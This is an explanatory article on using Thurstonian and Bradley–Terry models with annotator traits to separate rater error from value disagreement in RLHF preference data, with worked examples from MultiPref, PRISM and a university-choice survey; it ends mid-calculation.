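# Thurstonian models with annotator covariates: separating rater error from value disagreement in RLHF preference data

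## Preference labels and Thurstone's model of comparison

Thurstonian models are statistical models of how people choose between two things. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed the first of them in 1927. He assumed that each option has a value to the person judging it, that this value varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever option has the higher value at the time. Later statisticians added terms for the people choosing, including their traits and tastes.

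Developers of language models now collect very similar data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show a person two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. The people who choose are called annotators, and each choice is a preference label. Annotators often disagree. A developer will want to correct for disagreements they attribute to careless reading, but may want to preserve those they attribute to different values, or at least know whose values prevailed. Thurstonian models with annotator covariates (recorded traits such as age, training or political views) seem able to distinguish these cases.

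*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates disagreement over length with two responses to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One spends 356 words on factors to consider, while the other uses 53 words and leaves the choice to personal preference. If 60 of 100 annotators chose the longer response, that count would fit any of three explanations. Some annotators may have judged poorly, by skimming or by missing a flaw. The responses may be so nearly equal that each choice was close to a coin toss. Or some people may want a full discussion and others a quick answer, however carefully they read.

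Disputed pairs are common. In MultiPref, the dataset that includes the necklace prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs, after excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

### From labels to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the usual training in three stages. First, developers train a model that can already predict text to imitate good responses written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give every response a numerical score that agrees with the annotators' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses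 earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its behavior after the first stage.

The reward model is often itself a language model, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. Write y₁ for the response that the annotator preferred and y₂ for the other. Training raises the average, over all labels, of

log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

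No symbol in this expression refers to the annotator. Two people who disagree about a pair contribute terms that push the score gap in opposite directions. If all 100 labels for the necklace pair go into the sum, and the reward model is free to fit that pair by itself, the best-fitting gap d between the two scores satisfies σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A reward model fitted to all labels as if one annotator had given them is called a pooled model. At best, it recovers the share of annotators on each side.

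Many developers discard even the vote share. Zhang and colleagues describe taking a majority vote and training on the winner as standard. The necklace pair then becomes a single label for the longer response, and the training objective for that pair keeps improving however large the gap between the two scores grows. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods therefore treat a 3 to 2 vote exactly like a 5 to 0 vote. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem because its objective also passes a difference between two responses through σ.

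Keeping every label helps less than the calculation above suggests. A real reward model has to generalize from the text of many prompts and cannot fit each pair separately. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both on majority votes and on all individual labels, the score gaps still looked similar for disputed pairs and pairs where annotators agreed.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard RLHF procedure assumes that every annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. A model of the annotators has to replace at least the third assumption with a more specific one. Thurstone's model is a natural starting point because the reward model's objective is already closely related to it.

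### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone worked with weights, shades of gray, handwriting samples and children's drawings, and he also had in mind opinions on disputed public issues. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he concluded that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a most common value, by more for some samples than for others. He spaced his scale so that these fluctuations would follow a normal distribution, and he acknowledged that the scale was an artificial construct.

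In modern notation, response i has a latent value Tᵢ at the moment of comparison. It comes from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The mean μᵢ is the response's worth. The annotator chooses i over j when Tᵢ exceeds Tⱼ. If ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations, the difference Tᵢ − Tⱼ is also normal, with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and variance σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ. The probability that this difference is positive is

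P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Thurstone wrote the same relation the other way round, solved for the difference in worth.

This version has too many unknowns to be of use. If every pair may have its own correlation, each new observed proportion brings a new unknown with it, and the equations can never catch up. With one correlation for the whole series, n items leave 2n − 1 unknowns to set against n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions, so the smallest solvable problem has five items. Thurstone went on to simplify in steps, which he numbered as cases. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case V also makes all the standard deviations equal, and the law shrinks to

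μᵢ − μⱼ = 1.4142 × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the proportion who chose i and the unit is the common standard deviation. The factor 1.4142 is √2, because the difference of two independent fluctuations has twice the variance of one. Most later writers absorb it by taking the standard deviation of the difference as the unit, which gives the form used from now on:

P(i over j) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ).

For the necklace pair, the longer response's scale value is higher by Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25 units (0.36 in Thurstone's own unit). Thurstone thought Case V was good enough for "rather coarse scaling".

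Case II matters most for preference labels. Thurstone derived the law for a single observer who judges the same pair many times, so σᵢ describes how much one person's impressions vary. In Case II he applied the same equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once. The single term σᵢ then combines the variation within each person with the lasting differences between people. He wrote that this extension was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of what it was judging.

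Preference datasets are Case II data. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on preference strength, notes that each comparison typically appears only once in large-scale RLHF. An annotator's liking for long answers, or dislike of refusals, is a prejudice for or against a particular element. Such prejudice is probably the norm for value-laden prompts, although Thurstone set it aside as a curiosity.

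### The logistic version, and why only differences count

Replacing the normal curve Φ with the logistic curve σ gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i over j) = σ(μᵢ − μⱼ) = e^μᵢ / (e^μᵢ + e^μⱼ).

Ernst Zermelo described the Bradley–Terry model in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952 (*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, 2023). The Elo rating system for chess players is closely related. The reward model's training objective uses the Bradley–Terry model with r(x, y) in place of the worth.

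The normal and logistic curves differ mostly in their units. A 60% choice probability corresponds to a difference of 0.25 under the normal curve and 0.41 under the logistic, and a 90% probability to 1.28 and 2.20, so the ratio stays between 1.6 and 1.7. At 99% it reaches 2.0 because the logistic curve has heavier tails. For the close pairs on which annotators disagree, the two curves give similar results once rescaled. The normal curve is more convenient when a model has several sources of variation, since the sum of normal taste differences and normal errors is also normal.

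Both versions depend on the worths only through their difference, so adding 5 to every μ changes no probability. Statisticians call a parameter identified when the distribution of the data determines its value. Differences in worth are identified, but absolute levels are not, however many choices we observe. Analysts therefore pick a zero, usually by making the worths sum to zero or by giving one item a worth of zero.

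The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) includes an example in which students in Vienna compared six European universities as places for a semester abroad. With Stockholm set to zero, the estimated worth was 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, so the model gives a probability of Φ(0.421) ≈ 0.66 that a student prefers London to Paris. In the data, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 were undecided. Dividing the undecided equally gives London 199 of 303, also 66%.

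Cattelan points out that two people can make identical choices throughout even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Likewise, the preference labels used to train reward models do not show whether either response was acceptable. Scores in RLHF are even less constrained, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave every choice probability unchanged. A score of 3 for an essay and 1 for a recipe therefore does not mean that the essay is the better response.

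### The general equation

Thurstone's Case V has one set of worths and no annotators. To bring the annotators in, let annotator a see response i first and response j second. The latent comparison is

zₐᵢⱼ = αₐ [ (μᵢ − μⱼ) + xₐ·(γᵢ − γⱼ) + (uₐᵢ − uₐⱼ) ] + bₐ + εₐᵢⱼ,

and the annotator chooses i when zₐᵢⱼ is positive. The parts are these:

- αₐ is the annotator's discrimination: how sharply the choices follow latent differences. At zero, the content of the responses has no influence. A large value means that the annotator is consistent, which is different from being right.
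- μᵢ − μⱼ is the difference in worth, on a scale that the model assumes all annotators share.
- xₐ·(γᵢ − γⱼ) is the covariate taste shift. The list xₐ holds the annotator's recorded traits, and γᵢ gives the amount by which each trait raises or lowers the value of response i. A trait that raises both responses equally cancels out, so age, for instance, can enter only through the kinds of response that older and younger people value differently.
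- uₐᵢ − uₐⱼ is the random taste shift. It comes from the random annotator effects, which are personal departures from the shared worths that the recorded traits do not explain. The model draws them from a population distribution.
- bₐ is position bias, a tendency to choose the response in first place (or in second, if bₐ is negative) whatever it contains. Home advantage enters models of sports results in the same way.
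- εₐᵢⱼ is the pair-specific error, peculiar to one annotator and one pair.

Without the pair-specific error, the model cannot account for circular choices. Suppose an annotator's latent values stay fixed while they compare three responses in all three pairings. Of the eight possible patterns of choice, six correspond to a ranking and two are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Fixed values cannot produce a circular pattern, so the model would give those two patterns a probability of zero, but real people do produce them. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, credit the psychometrician Yoshio Takane with solving this problem by adding a random error to each comparison.

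If the error has a standard normal distribution, annotator a chooses i with probability Φ(αₐ[…] + bₐ), where the bracket holds the three differences above. Suppose that the longer necklace response comes first and leads by 0.5 in worth. One annotator's background as a copy editor lowers that lead by 0.3, and personal taste lowers it by another 0.1, so the bracket equals 0.1. With a discrimination of 1.5 and a position bias of 0.1, this annotator chooses the longer response with probability Φ(1.5 × 0.1 + 0.1) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60. The share that a developer observes across 100 annotators is an average of 100 such probabilities, and very different groups of annotators can have the same average.

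The scale of the bracketed expression is also arbitrary, because doubling everything inside the brackets and halving every αₐ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the typical discrimination, for example by setting its geometric mean to 1. Labels that record ties or preference strength need additional cut-points along the z scale.

Familiar methods are special cases of this equation or closely related to it. If every αₐ equals 1 and there are no taste shifts or position bias, it reduces to Case V or, with a logistic error, to the pooled reward model. Other methods keep only a term similar to discrimination. Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a latent true preference, and score each annotator by how often their labels match it. *RE-PO* (2025) also estimates a reliability for each annotator. Without a term for taste, such models can represent an annotator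 with steady minority tastes only as less reliable. Huang and colleagues say they do not intend the latent preference as a single objectively correct answer, but their method still treats departures from it as errors.

### Three datasets

Estimating annotator terms requires a record of who gave each label, and such records are rare. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for preference datasets with several annotators per item and found few that retain the individual labels. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, was first released with aggregated scores and no annotator identities, although Zhang and colleagues later released its individual annotations. Three datasets recur below, and none was built for fitting the general equation.

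PRISM has the most varied annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, surveyed them about their backgrounds and values, and collected their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects in some conversations. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

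MultiPref comes closest to ordinary RLHF data. It has 10,461 pairs of responses, and Jha reports that two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale that allows ties. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) counts 41,844 annotations in total and notes that annotators also compared the responses separately for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues give the number of annotators as 189, while *RE-PO* and *ResponseRank* both give 227. The larger figure is probably safer, since *RE-PO* reports it as the number of unique annotators in the official training split.

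In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with an example at each end of the scale. They favored borderline prompts on which people were likely to disagree. The dataset contains no responses to the prompts.

| | PRISM | MultiPref | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries | 227 crowdworkers (189 by another count), some screened as experts | 100 crowdworkers in the United States |
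| Choices or ratings | Ratings of responses, 1–100 | Choices between two responses, five-point scale | Ratings of prompts for harm, 0–100 |
| Labels per item | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Annotator identifiers | Yes, pseudonymous | Yes | Yes, anonymous |
| Recorded traits | Demographics, use of language models, stated preferences, self-described values | Education and expertise | 10 demographic and 21 psychological measures |

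Ratings can partly substitute for choices. In PRISM, four rated answers yield six comparisons if we treat the higher-scored answer in each pair as the one chosen. But these comparisons can never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so they carry no trace of pair-specific error. They also have no first and second positions, so they can't be used to estimate position bias. A more serious obstacle is that, as Jha observes, no two PRISM annotators rated the same item. When two annotators seem to value different things, the evidence comes from different prompts and answers, and only a model of what those texts have in common can connect it.

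MultiPref has this overlap, but only four annotators label each comparison. They cannot split 60 to 40; without ties, the nearest possible splits are 2 to 2 and 3 to 1. Almost all the information about an annotator's taste or discrimination therefore has to come from that person's other labels, about 184 on average if the count of 227 annotators is right.

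## Errors, biases and differences in values

The general equation has terms for discrimination, taste and position, but none for error or values. An analyst who wants to correct errors and preserve values must therefore decide which parts of the equation to treat as error and which as values. This is difficult because both concepts refer to what an annotator would choose under better conditions, while a preference label records only what the annotator chose.

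Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. One response is short and confident, and the other is longer and explains when to see a doctor. Most annotators choose the longer response, but one chooses the shorter. At least seven things could explain the odd choice:

- A slip: the annotator lost concentration or clicked the wrong button, and would choose the longer response on a second reading.
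- Lack of knowledge: the shorter response gives an unsafe dose, and the annotator does not know it.
- Bias toward an irrelevant feature: a confident tone sways the annotator, here and in other pairs, although tone has no bearing on the criterion.
- A different reading of the criterion: the instructions ask which response is more "helpful". This annotator takes that to mean easy to act on, and the others take it to mean thorough.
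- An answer without an opinion: the annotator has no preference, but the task requires a choice.
- A preference made up on the spot: the annotator had no view beforehand and formed one from whatever stood out. Another wording might have led to the opposite choice.
- Value disagreement: the annotator has read both responses, understands the medicine and agrees with the others about what "helpful" means, yet cares more about letting parents act quickly than about caution.

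Value disagreement is generally a difference that would remain if each annotator were informed, attentive and judging by the same criterion. An error is a choice that the annotator would change under those conditions. Slips, lack of knowledge and bias all cause errors, and bias causes them consistently in one direction. A difference in how annotators interpret the criterion fits neither definition well, since each annotator may be applying their own interpretation perfectly.

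Systematic variation between annotators can come from errors and biases as well as from differences in values. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of how researchers in language processing model disagreement, separates random from systematic variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. Random variation is common. The survey cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Ignorance of safe doses and a preference for confident prose, however, are systematic, and a model can learn them as easily as it can learn a political conviction.

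In the general equation, slips lower an annotator's discrimination. Answers given without an opinion do too, unless the annotator falls back on a habit such as clicking the first response, which appears as position bias. Bias toward a feature, a different reading and a difference in values all raise or lower the latent value of particular kinds of response, so all three appear in the taste shift. Lack of knowledge can lower discrimination or contribute to the taste shift. For example, an annotator who cannot tell which dose is safe may guess, or may favor whichever response sounds more certain.

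### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories, according to how much the answers reveal about what people value.

A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions again months later. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. When a language model declined to take a side on whether Kanye West is a good role model, one annotator scored the reply 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. A measurement artifact comes from a flawed task or an inattentive annotator,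 as when an annotator gave 47 points to a response that only repeated the prompt. A genuine preference is stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and it fits the person's related attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, repairing the task where it produces artifacts, and training on genuine preferences. They argue that treating all four kinds of response as one kind of noise would hide the difference between an answer that carries no information about values and one that carries information only under a particular framing. They agree that models exist with enough annotator parameters that they could absorb all four.

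Their categories do not correspond exactly to errors and values. Someone who always prefers confident medical advice, and never learns that some of it is wrong, will look as stable as someone with a considered view. Consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each can apply their interpretation faithfully for hundreds of pairs. The distinction matters because a developer might personalize the model if the annotators' values differ, but should rewrite the instructions if they interpret the word differently.

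Ghafouri and colleagues also had to use their own judgment to classify inconsistent answers. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They classified the ratings of the greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain them. That seems right, but it depends on the researchers' sense of what people can care about, which cannot be inferred from the ratings alone.

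### What disputed responses differ in

Zhang and colleagues read disputed response pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded what seemed to have caused each dispute. They listed ten causes in four classes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
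| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

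The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because a pair can have several causes. They are also rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was 0.59 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors, since factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of them. The counts are strong evidence that disagreement is not all random, but weaker evidence about values, because the coders looked at the texts and had to infer the annotators' reasons. When one response in a disputed pair is long and the other short, length is a reasonable guess at the cause, but it could have swayed either an annotator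 who wanted detail or one who skimmed and mistook length for quality.

The "errors" row counts disputes over mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed and forgiven, so it is not an upper limit on mistakes by the annotators. A ratio of values to errors from one dataset also would not carry over to another, since disputes over safety refusals account for 16% of the MultiPref cases and none in HelpSteer2.

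### Four hard cases

A preference for longer answers is the most common case in both datasets, and nearly every definition above could apply to it. An annotator might use length as a shortcut for effort, believe that padding contains useful information, read "better" as "more complete", or simply like detail. One test is a pair in which the longer response only repeats itself. An annotator who still chose the longer response would probably be relying on a shortcut, assuming that hardly anyone values repetition for its own sake.

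A covariate for medical training would combine several causes of disagreement between nurses and laypeople in one coefficient. Suppose a nurse and a layperson compare two responses that give medical advice. If one response contains an unsafe dose and the layperson would switch preference after learning this, the layperson made an error. Xu and Jurgens warn that majority voting does badly on complex tasks because the true experts may be outnumbered. If both responses are accurate but one uses clinical language and the other plain words, Zhang and colleagues would count the disagreement under complexity, and the layperson is the better judge of which response a layperson can use. The nurse may also favor caution because of professional norms, which are values that a well-informed patient could reject.

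An annotator who always prefers refusals may hold a firm view about safety, may have read the task as choosing the less harmful response, or may have noticed that refusals are short and quick to recognize. Comparing the annotator's choices across prompts can help distinguish these explanations. In one MultiPref pair, the prompt asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response objects to the practice. In another, the prompt is a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", and one response says that the expression cannot be evaluated. Concern about harm could explain choosing the objection but hardly explains choosing the refusal to do arithmetic, so an annotator who chose both seems more likely to be following a rule of thumb.

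An annotator who consistently chooses the response that the majority rejects may share the majority's values exactly but have mixed up the buttons, or may understand the buttons and hold the opposite values. If the reversal appears only on political prompts, opposite values are believable. If it extends to pairs in which one response is gibberish, mixed-up buttons are the better guess, although a person who truly preferred gibberish would produce the same labels.

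### Why a steady bias has the same form as a value

In all four cases, the choices narrowed down the explanations only with help from a belief about what people could reasonably want. The length case shows why more labels would not remove the need for that belief. Let ℓᵢ be the length of response i in hundreds of words. The argument has four premises:

1. If an annotator values length, the latent comparison gains a term vₐ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ), where vₐ is the value of a hundred extra words to annotator a.
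2. If length biases the annotator, the comparison gains a term βₐ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ), where βₐ is the strength of the pull.
3. The probability of each choice depends on these terms only through their sum, (vₐ + βₐ)(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ).
4. To call part of an annotator's preference for length a bias is to say how large βₐ is.

Labels can identify the sum κₐ = vₐ + βₐ. But for any value of vₐ, setting βₐ = κₐ − vₐ gives every possible set of labels the same probability. The labels therefore cannot determine βₐ, so anyone who calls the preference a bias must get vₐ from another source.

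The two necklace responses differ by 303 words, so ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ is 3.03. If they are otherwise equal in worth and an annotator has κₐ = 0.1, a discrimination of 1 and no position bias, the annotator chooses the longer response with probability Φ(0.303) ≈ 0.62. This annotator could value length (vₐ = 0.1, βₐ = 0), be indifferent to length but easily impressed by it (vₐ = 0, βₐ = 0.1), or mildly dislike length but be even more easily impressed by it (vₐ = −0.05, βₐ = 0.15). A reward model meant to serve the annotator's values should favor the longer response by 0.30 in the first case, favor neither in the second, and favor the shorter by 0.15 in the third.

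The premise easiest to challenge is that biases and values add the same kind of term to the model. Many biases depend on conditions that should not affect values. If κₐ fell by half when annotators had twice as long to read, the lost half would look like a bias. Position bias is even easier to isolate because swapping the order of two responses doesn't change their content. These comparisons are worth making, but they measure an effect without establishing whether it is a bias or a value. We count position as a bias because we are confident that appearing first does not make a response better. Using the slower choices as the guide to values likewise assumes that slower judgment is better.

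A bias that all annotators share is harder to notice because it causes no disagreement and becomes part of the shared worths. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that RLHF annotators as a group often favor long responses. A model of the differences between annotators would not correct that shared bias.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The problem extends well beyond length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. The person's behavior is a policy π, which lists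 what they would do in every situation. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that π is fully known, so further observation could add nothing. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. In annotation, π would be a person's choices for all possible pairs. Those choices rule out no set of values, because a person with any values could have made them through some pattern of misjudgment.

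A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They then exhibit three absurd explanations that are close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants precisely whatever they do, and therefore never makes a mistake.
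- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails to get it.

A short program can construct each of these from π, so none is much more complex than π. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image. If the planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behavior as (p, R) and is almost equally complex. For example, the annotator who reverses the majority order may have good judgment and opposite values, or the majority's values and perfectly inverted judgment. The general equation has the same symmetry if αₐ can be negative.

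Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a full explanation would have to quantify every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product. The conjecture is plausible but less secure than the rest of their case, because a complex explanation could still be the shortest one that produces complex behavior. The mirror-image result does not depend on this conjecture.

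The theorem matters when a developer wants to remove annotators' mistakes and keep their values. It doesn't prevent the developer from predicting what annotators will choose, since every compatible pair gives the same predictions.

### Where an outside standard could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want or how they reason that observation alone cannot justify. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. For annotation, one might assume that nobody wants an unsafe dose, or that people choose the response they consider better more often than the one they consider worse.

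Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two assumptions on simulated agents, some of them shortsighted or overconfident, that moved around a grid in search of rewards. The first was that the agent plans nearly optimally, and the second was that the researchers know what the agent wants in some tasks, so they can learn its biases there and correct for them elsewhere. The known tasks work much like anchors, the pairs or features that an analyst assumes all annotators value alike. Learning the biases could beat assuming the wrong ones, but errors from the neural network that stood in for the planner outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues also caution that people probably have different biases in different tasks. An annotator's bias toward confident prose on medical anchors may likewise be a poor guide to how they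 judge essays.

When Armstrong posted a short version of the theorem on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that a few obvious constraints would be enough to infer what people want. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning to make a sandwich and had not stabbed themselves, and took this as sufficient reason to discard the theory that people want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong replied that such examples do eliminate candidates, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that ruling out enough of them amounts to specifying the answer by hand. Both points apply to preference labels. A few anchor comparisons in which one response is gibberish could expose the annotator with swapped buttons, but they would give no information about how much of κₐ reflects values.

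*Learning human preferences* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful scenario in which an algorithm learns from a few labeled examples of biases and preferences to recognize the rest. In the pessimistic scenario it cannot, because biases have too little in common. Armstrong considers anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, formally very close to a taste and quite different from hindsight bias. A rater's liking for long responses seems to be similar to anchoring in this respect.

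Another possible standard is the annotator's own reflection. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases, such as racial bias, affect actions more than approval. A developer could tell an annotator that they chose the longer response in 90% of pairs and ask whether they stand by that. If the annotator did not, calling the preference a bias would rest on the annotator's authority rather than the developer's.

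But reflection can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can alter how people assess their own values. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people construct preferences from memory, social context and identity, and that rationality is itself a norm they learn. On that view, an annotator who reflects constructs another preference under a different norm, and it remains unclear why that norm should prevail.

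Developers usually settle what counts as an error with written guidelines. They can specify that length doesn't matter, or that a wrong dose outweighs any merit of style, and departures from the guidelines then count as errors by agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, explain that this works for tasks with one right answer, such as counting the words in a document, where any disagreement is noise. They expect reasonable people to differ on tasks such as identifying sexist language, which draw on people's own beliefs and experiences.

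Detailed rules can still produce agreement on tasks of the latter kind. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose designers concentrated on getting coders to agree. The coders did, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, where few viewers would have put it. Similarly, a guideline that told annotators to ignore length might remove most of the disagreement over the necklace responses, including disagreement from people who wanted a full discussion.

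## Annotator traits that change which response is preferred

To learn whether a disagreement reflects values, a developer can start by checking who disagrees with whom. In the general equation, an annotator's recorded traits affect preferences through the covariate taste shift, xₐ·(γᵢ − γⱼ). Anything a trait adds equally to both responses cancels out.

### Why a general liking cancels out

Take age as the only trait and ignore the other annotator terms. Annotator a, aged xₐ, gives response i the latent value μᵢ + γᵢxₐ and response j the value μⱼ + γⱼxₐ, where γᵢ is the amount that each year of age adds to the value of response i. The probability of choosing i is

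Φ( (μᵢ + γᵢxₐ) − (μⱼ + γⱼxₐ) ) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) + (γᵢ − γⱼ)xₐ ).

Age affects which response an annotator prefers only when its coefficients for the two responses, γᵢ and γⱼ, differ. If each year of age adds 0.02 to the value of both responses, a 70-year-old values each one 0.8 units more than a 30-year-old does, but both people choose i with the same probability. Suppose instead that a formal and a chatty response otherwise have equal value, and each year of age adds 0.02 to the value of the formal one and 0.01 to that of the chatty one. The 70-year-old then prefers the formal response with probability Φ(0.7) ≈ 0.76, and the 30-year-old with probability Φ(0.3) ≈ 0.62.

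Cattelan therefore rules out traits such as age unless they interact with the objects that people compare. Models of consumer choice have the same restriction. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, uses the example of age and the choice between car and bus. An analyst can estimate only the difference between the two age effects, and so has to set one of them to zero. (Age might also make an annotator less consistent or more inclined to click the first response, but those effects belong to discrimination and position bias.)

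A trait's coefficient for one option is easy to misread because it is meaningful only relative to that trait's coefficients for the other options. Schauberger and Tutz (2017), in *Subject-specific modelling of paired comparison data*, analyzed the ratings, from −5 to +5, that 1,921 German voters gave five parties before the 2013 federal election. Schauberger and Tutz subtracted the ratings to get comparisons and made the five coefficients for each trait sum to zero. In logistic units, each year of age changed the attractiveness of the conservative CDU/CSU by 0.016, of the Social Democrats by 0.000 and of the Greens by −0.014. The zero means that age's effect on support for the Social Democrats equals the average across the five parties, not that age has no effect on it. Compared with a 30-year-old, a 70-year-old leaned 0.64 units further toward the CDU/CSU over the Social Democrats, and 0.56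 units further toward the Social Democrats over the Greens.

If older voters also rated all five parties higher, the subtraction removed that difference, too. Schauberger and Tutz consider this an advantage because people use rating scales differently. PRISM's ratings lose the same information when we turn them into comparisons.

### One coefficient for each university

The survey of 303 Vienna students used to estimate the worths of London and Paris also recorded the students' traits. The most direct model gives every university its own coefficient for every trait. Each trait adds five coefficients, because the sixth university's coefficient is fixed at zero. Casalicchio, Tutz and Schauberger (2015), in *Subject-specific Bradley–Terry–Luce models with implicit variable selection*, started with eight traits, so they had 40 interactions to consider.

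Cattelan keeps only a few interactions expected in advance, such as the one between knowledge of French and Paris. Cattelan also models each university's worth using its location and specialty, with the two finance schools, St. Gallen and Stockholm, at zero.

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| University specializes in economics (London, Milan) | 0.757 | 0.066 |
| University specializes in management (Paris, Barcelona) | 0.789 | 0.080 |
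| University is in a Latin country (Paris, Milan, Barcelona) | −0.835 | 0.071 |
| Student knows English × London | 0.141 | 0.075 |
| Student knows French × Paris | 0.652 | 0.049 |
| Student knows Italian × Milan | 1.004 | 0.094 |
| Student knows Spanish × Barcelona | 0.831 | 0.095 |
| Student's subject is management × university specializes in it | 0.238 | 0.054 |

Consider a management student who knows English and French and compares London with Paris. The latent values are

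London: 0.757 + 0.141 = 0.898

Paris: 0.789 − 0.835 + 0.652 + 0.238 = 0.844

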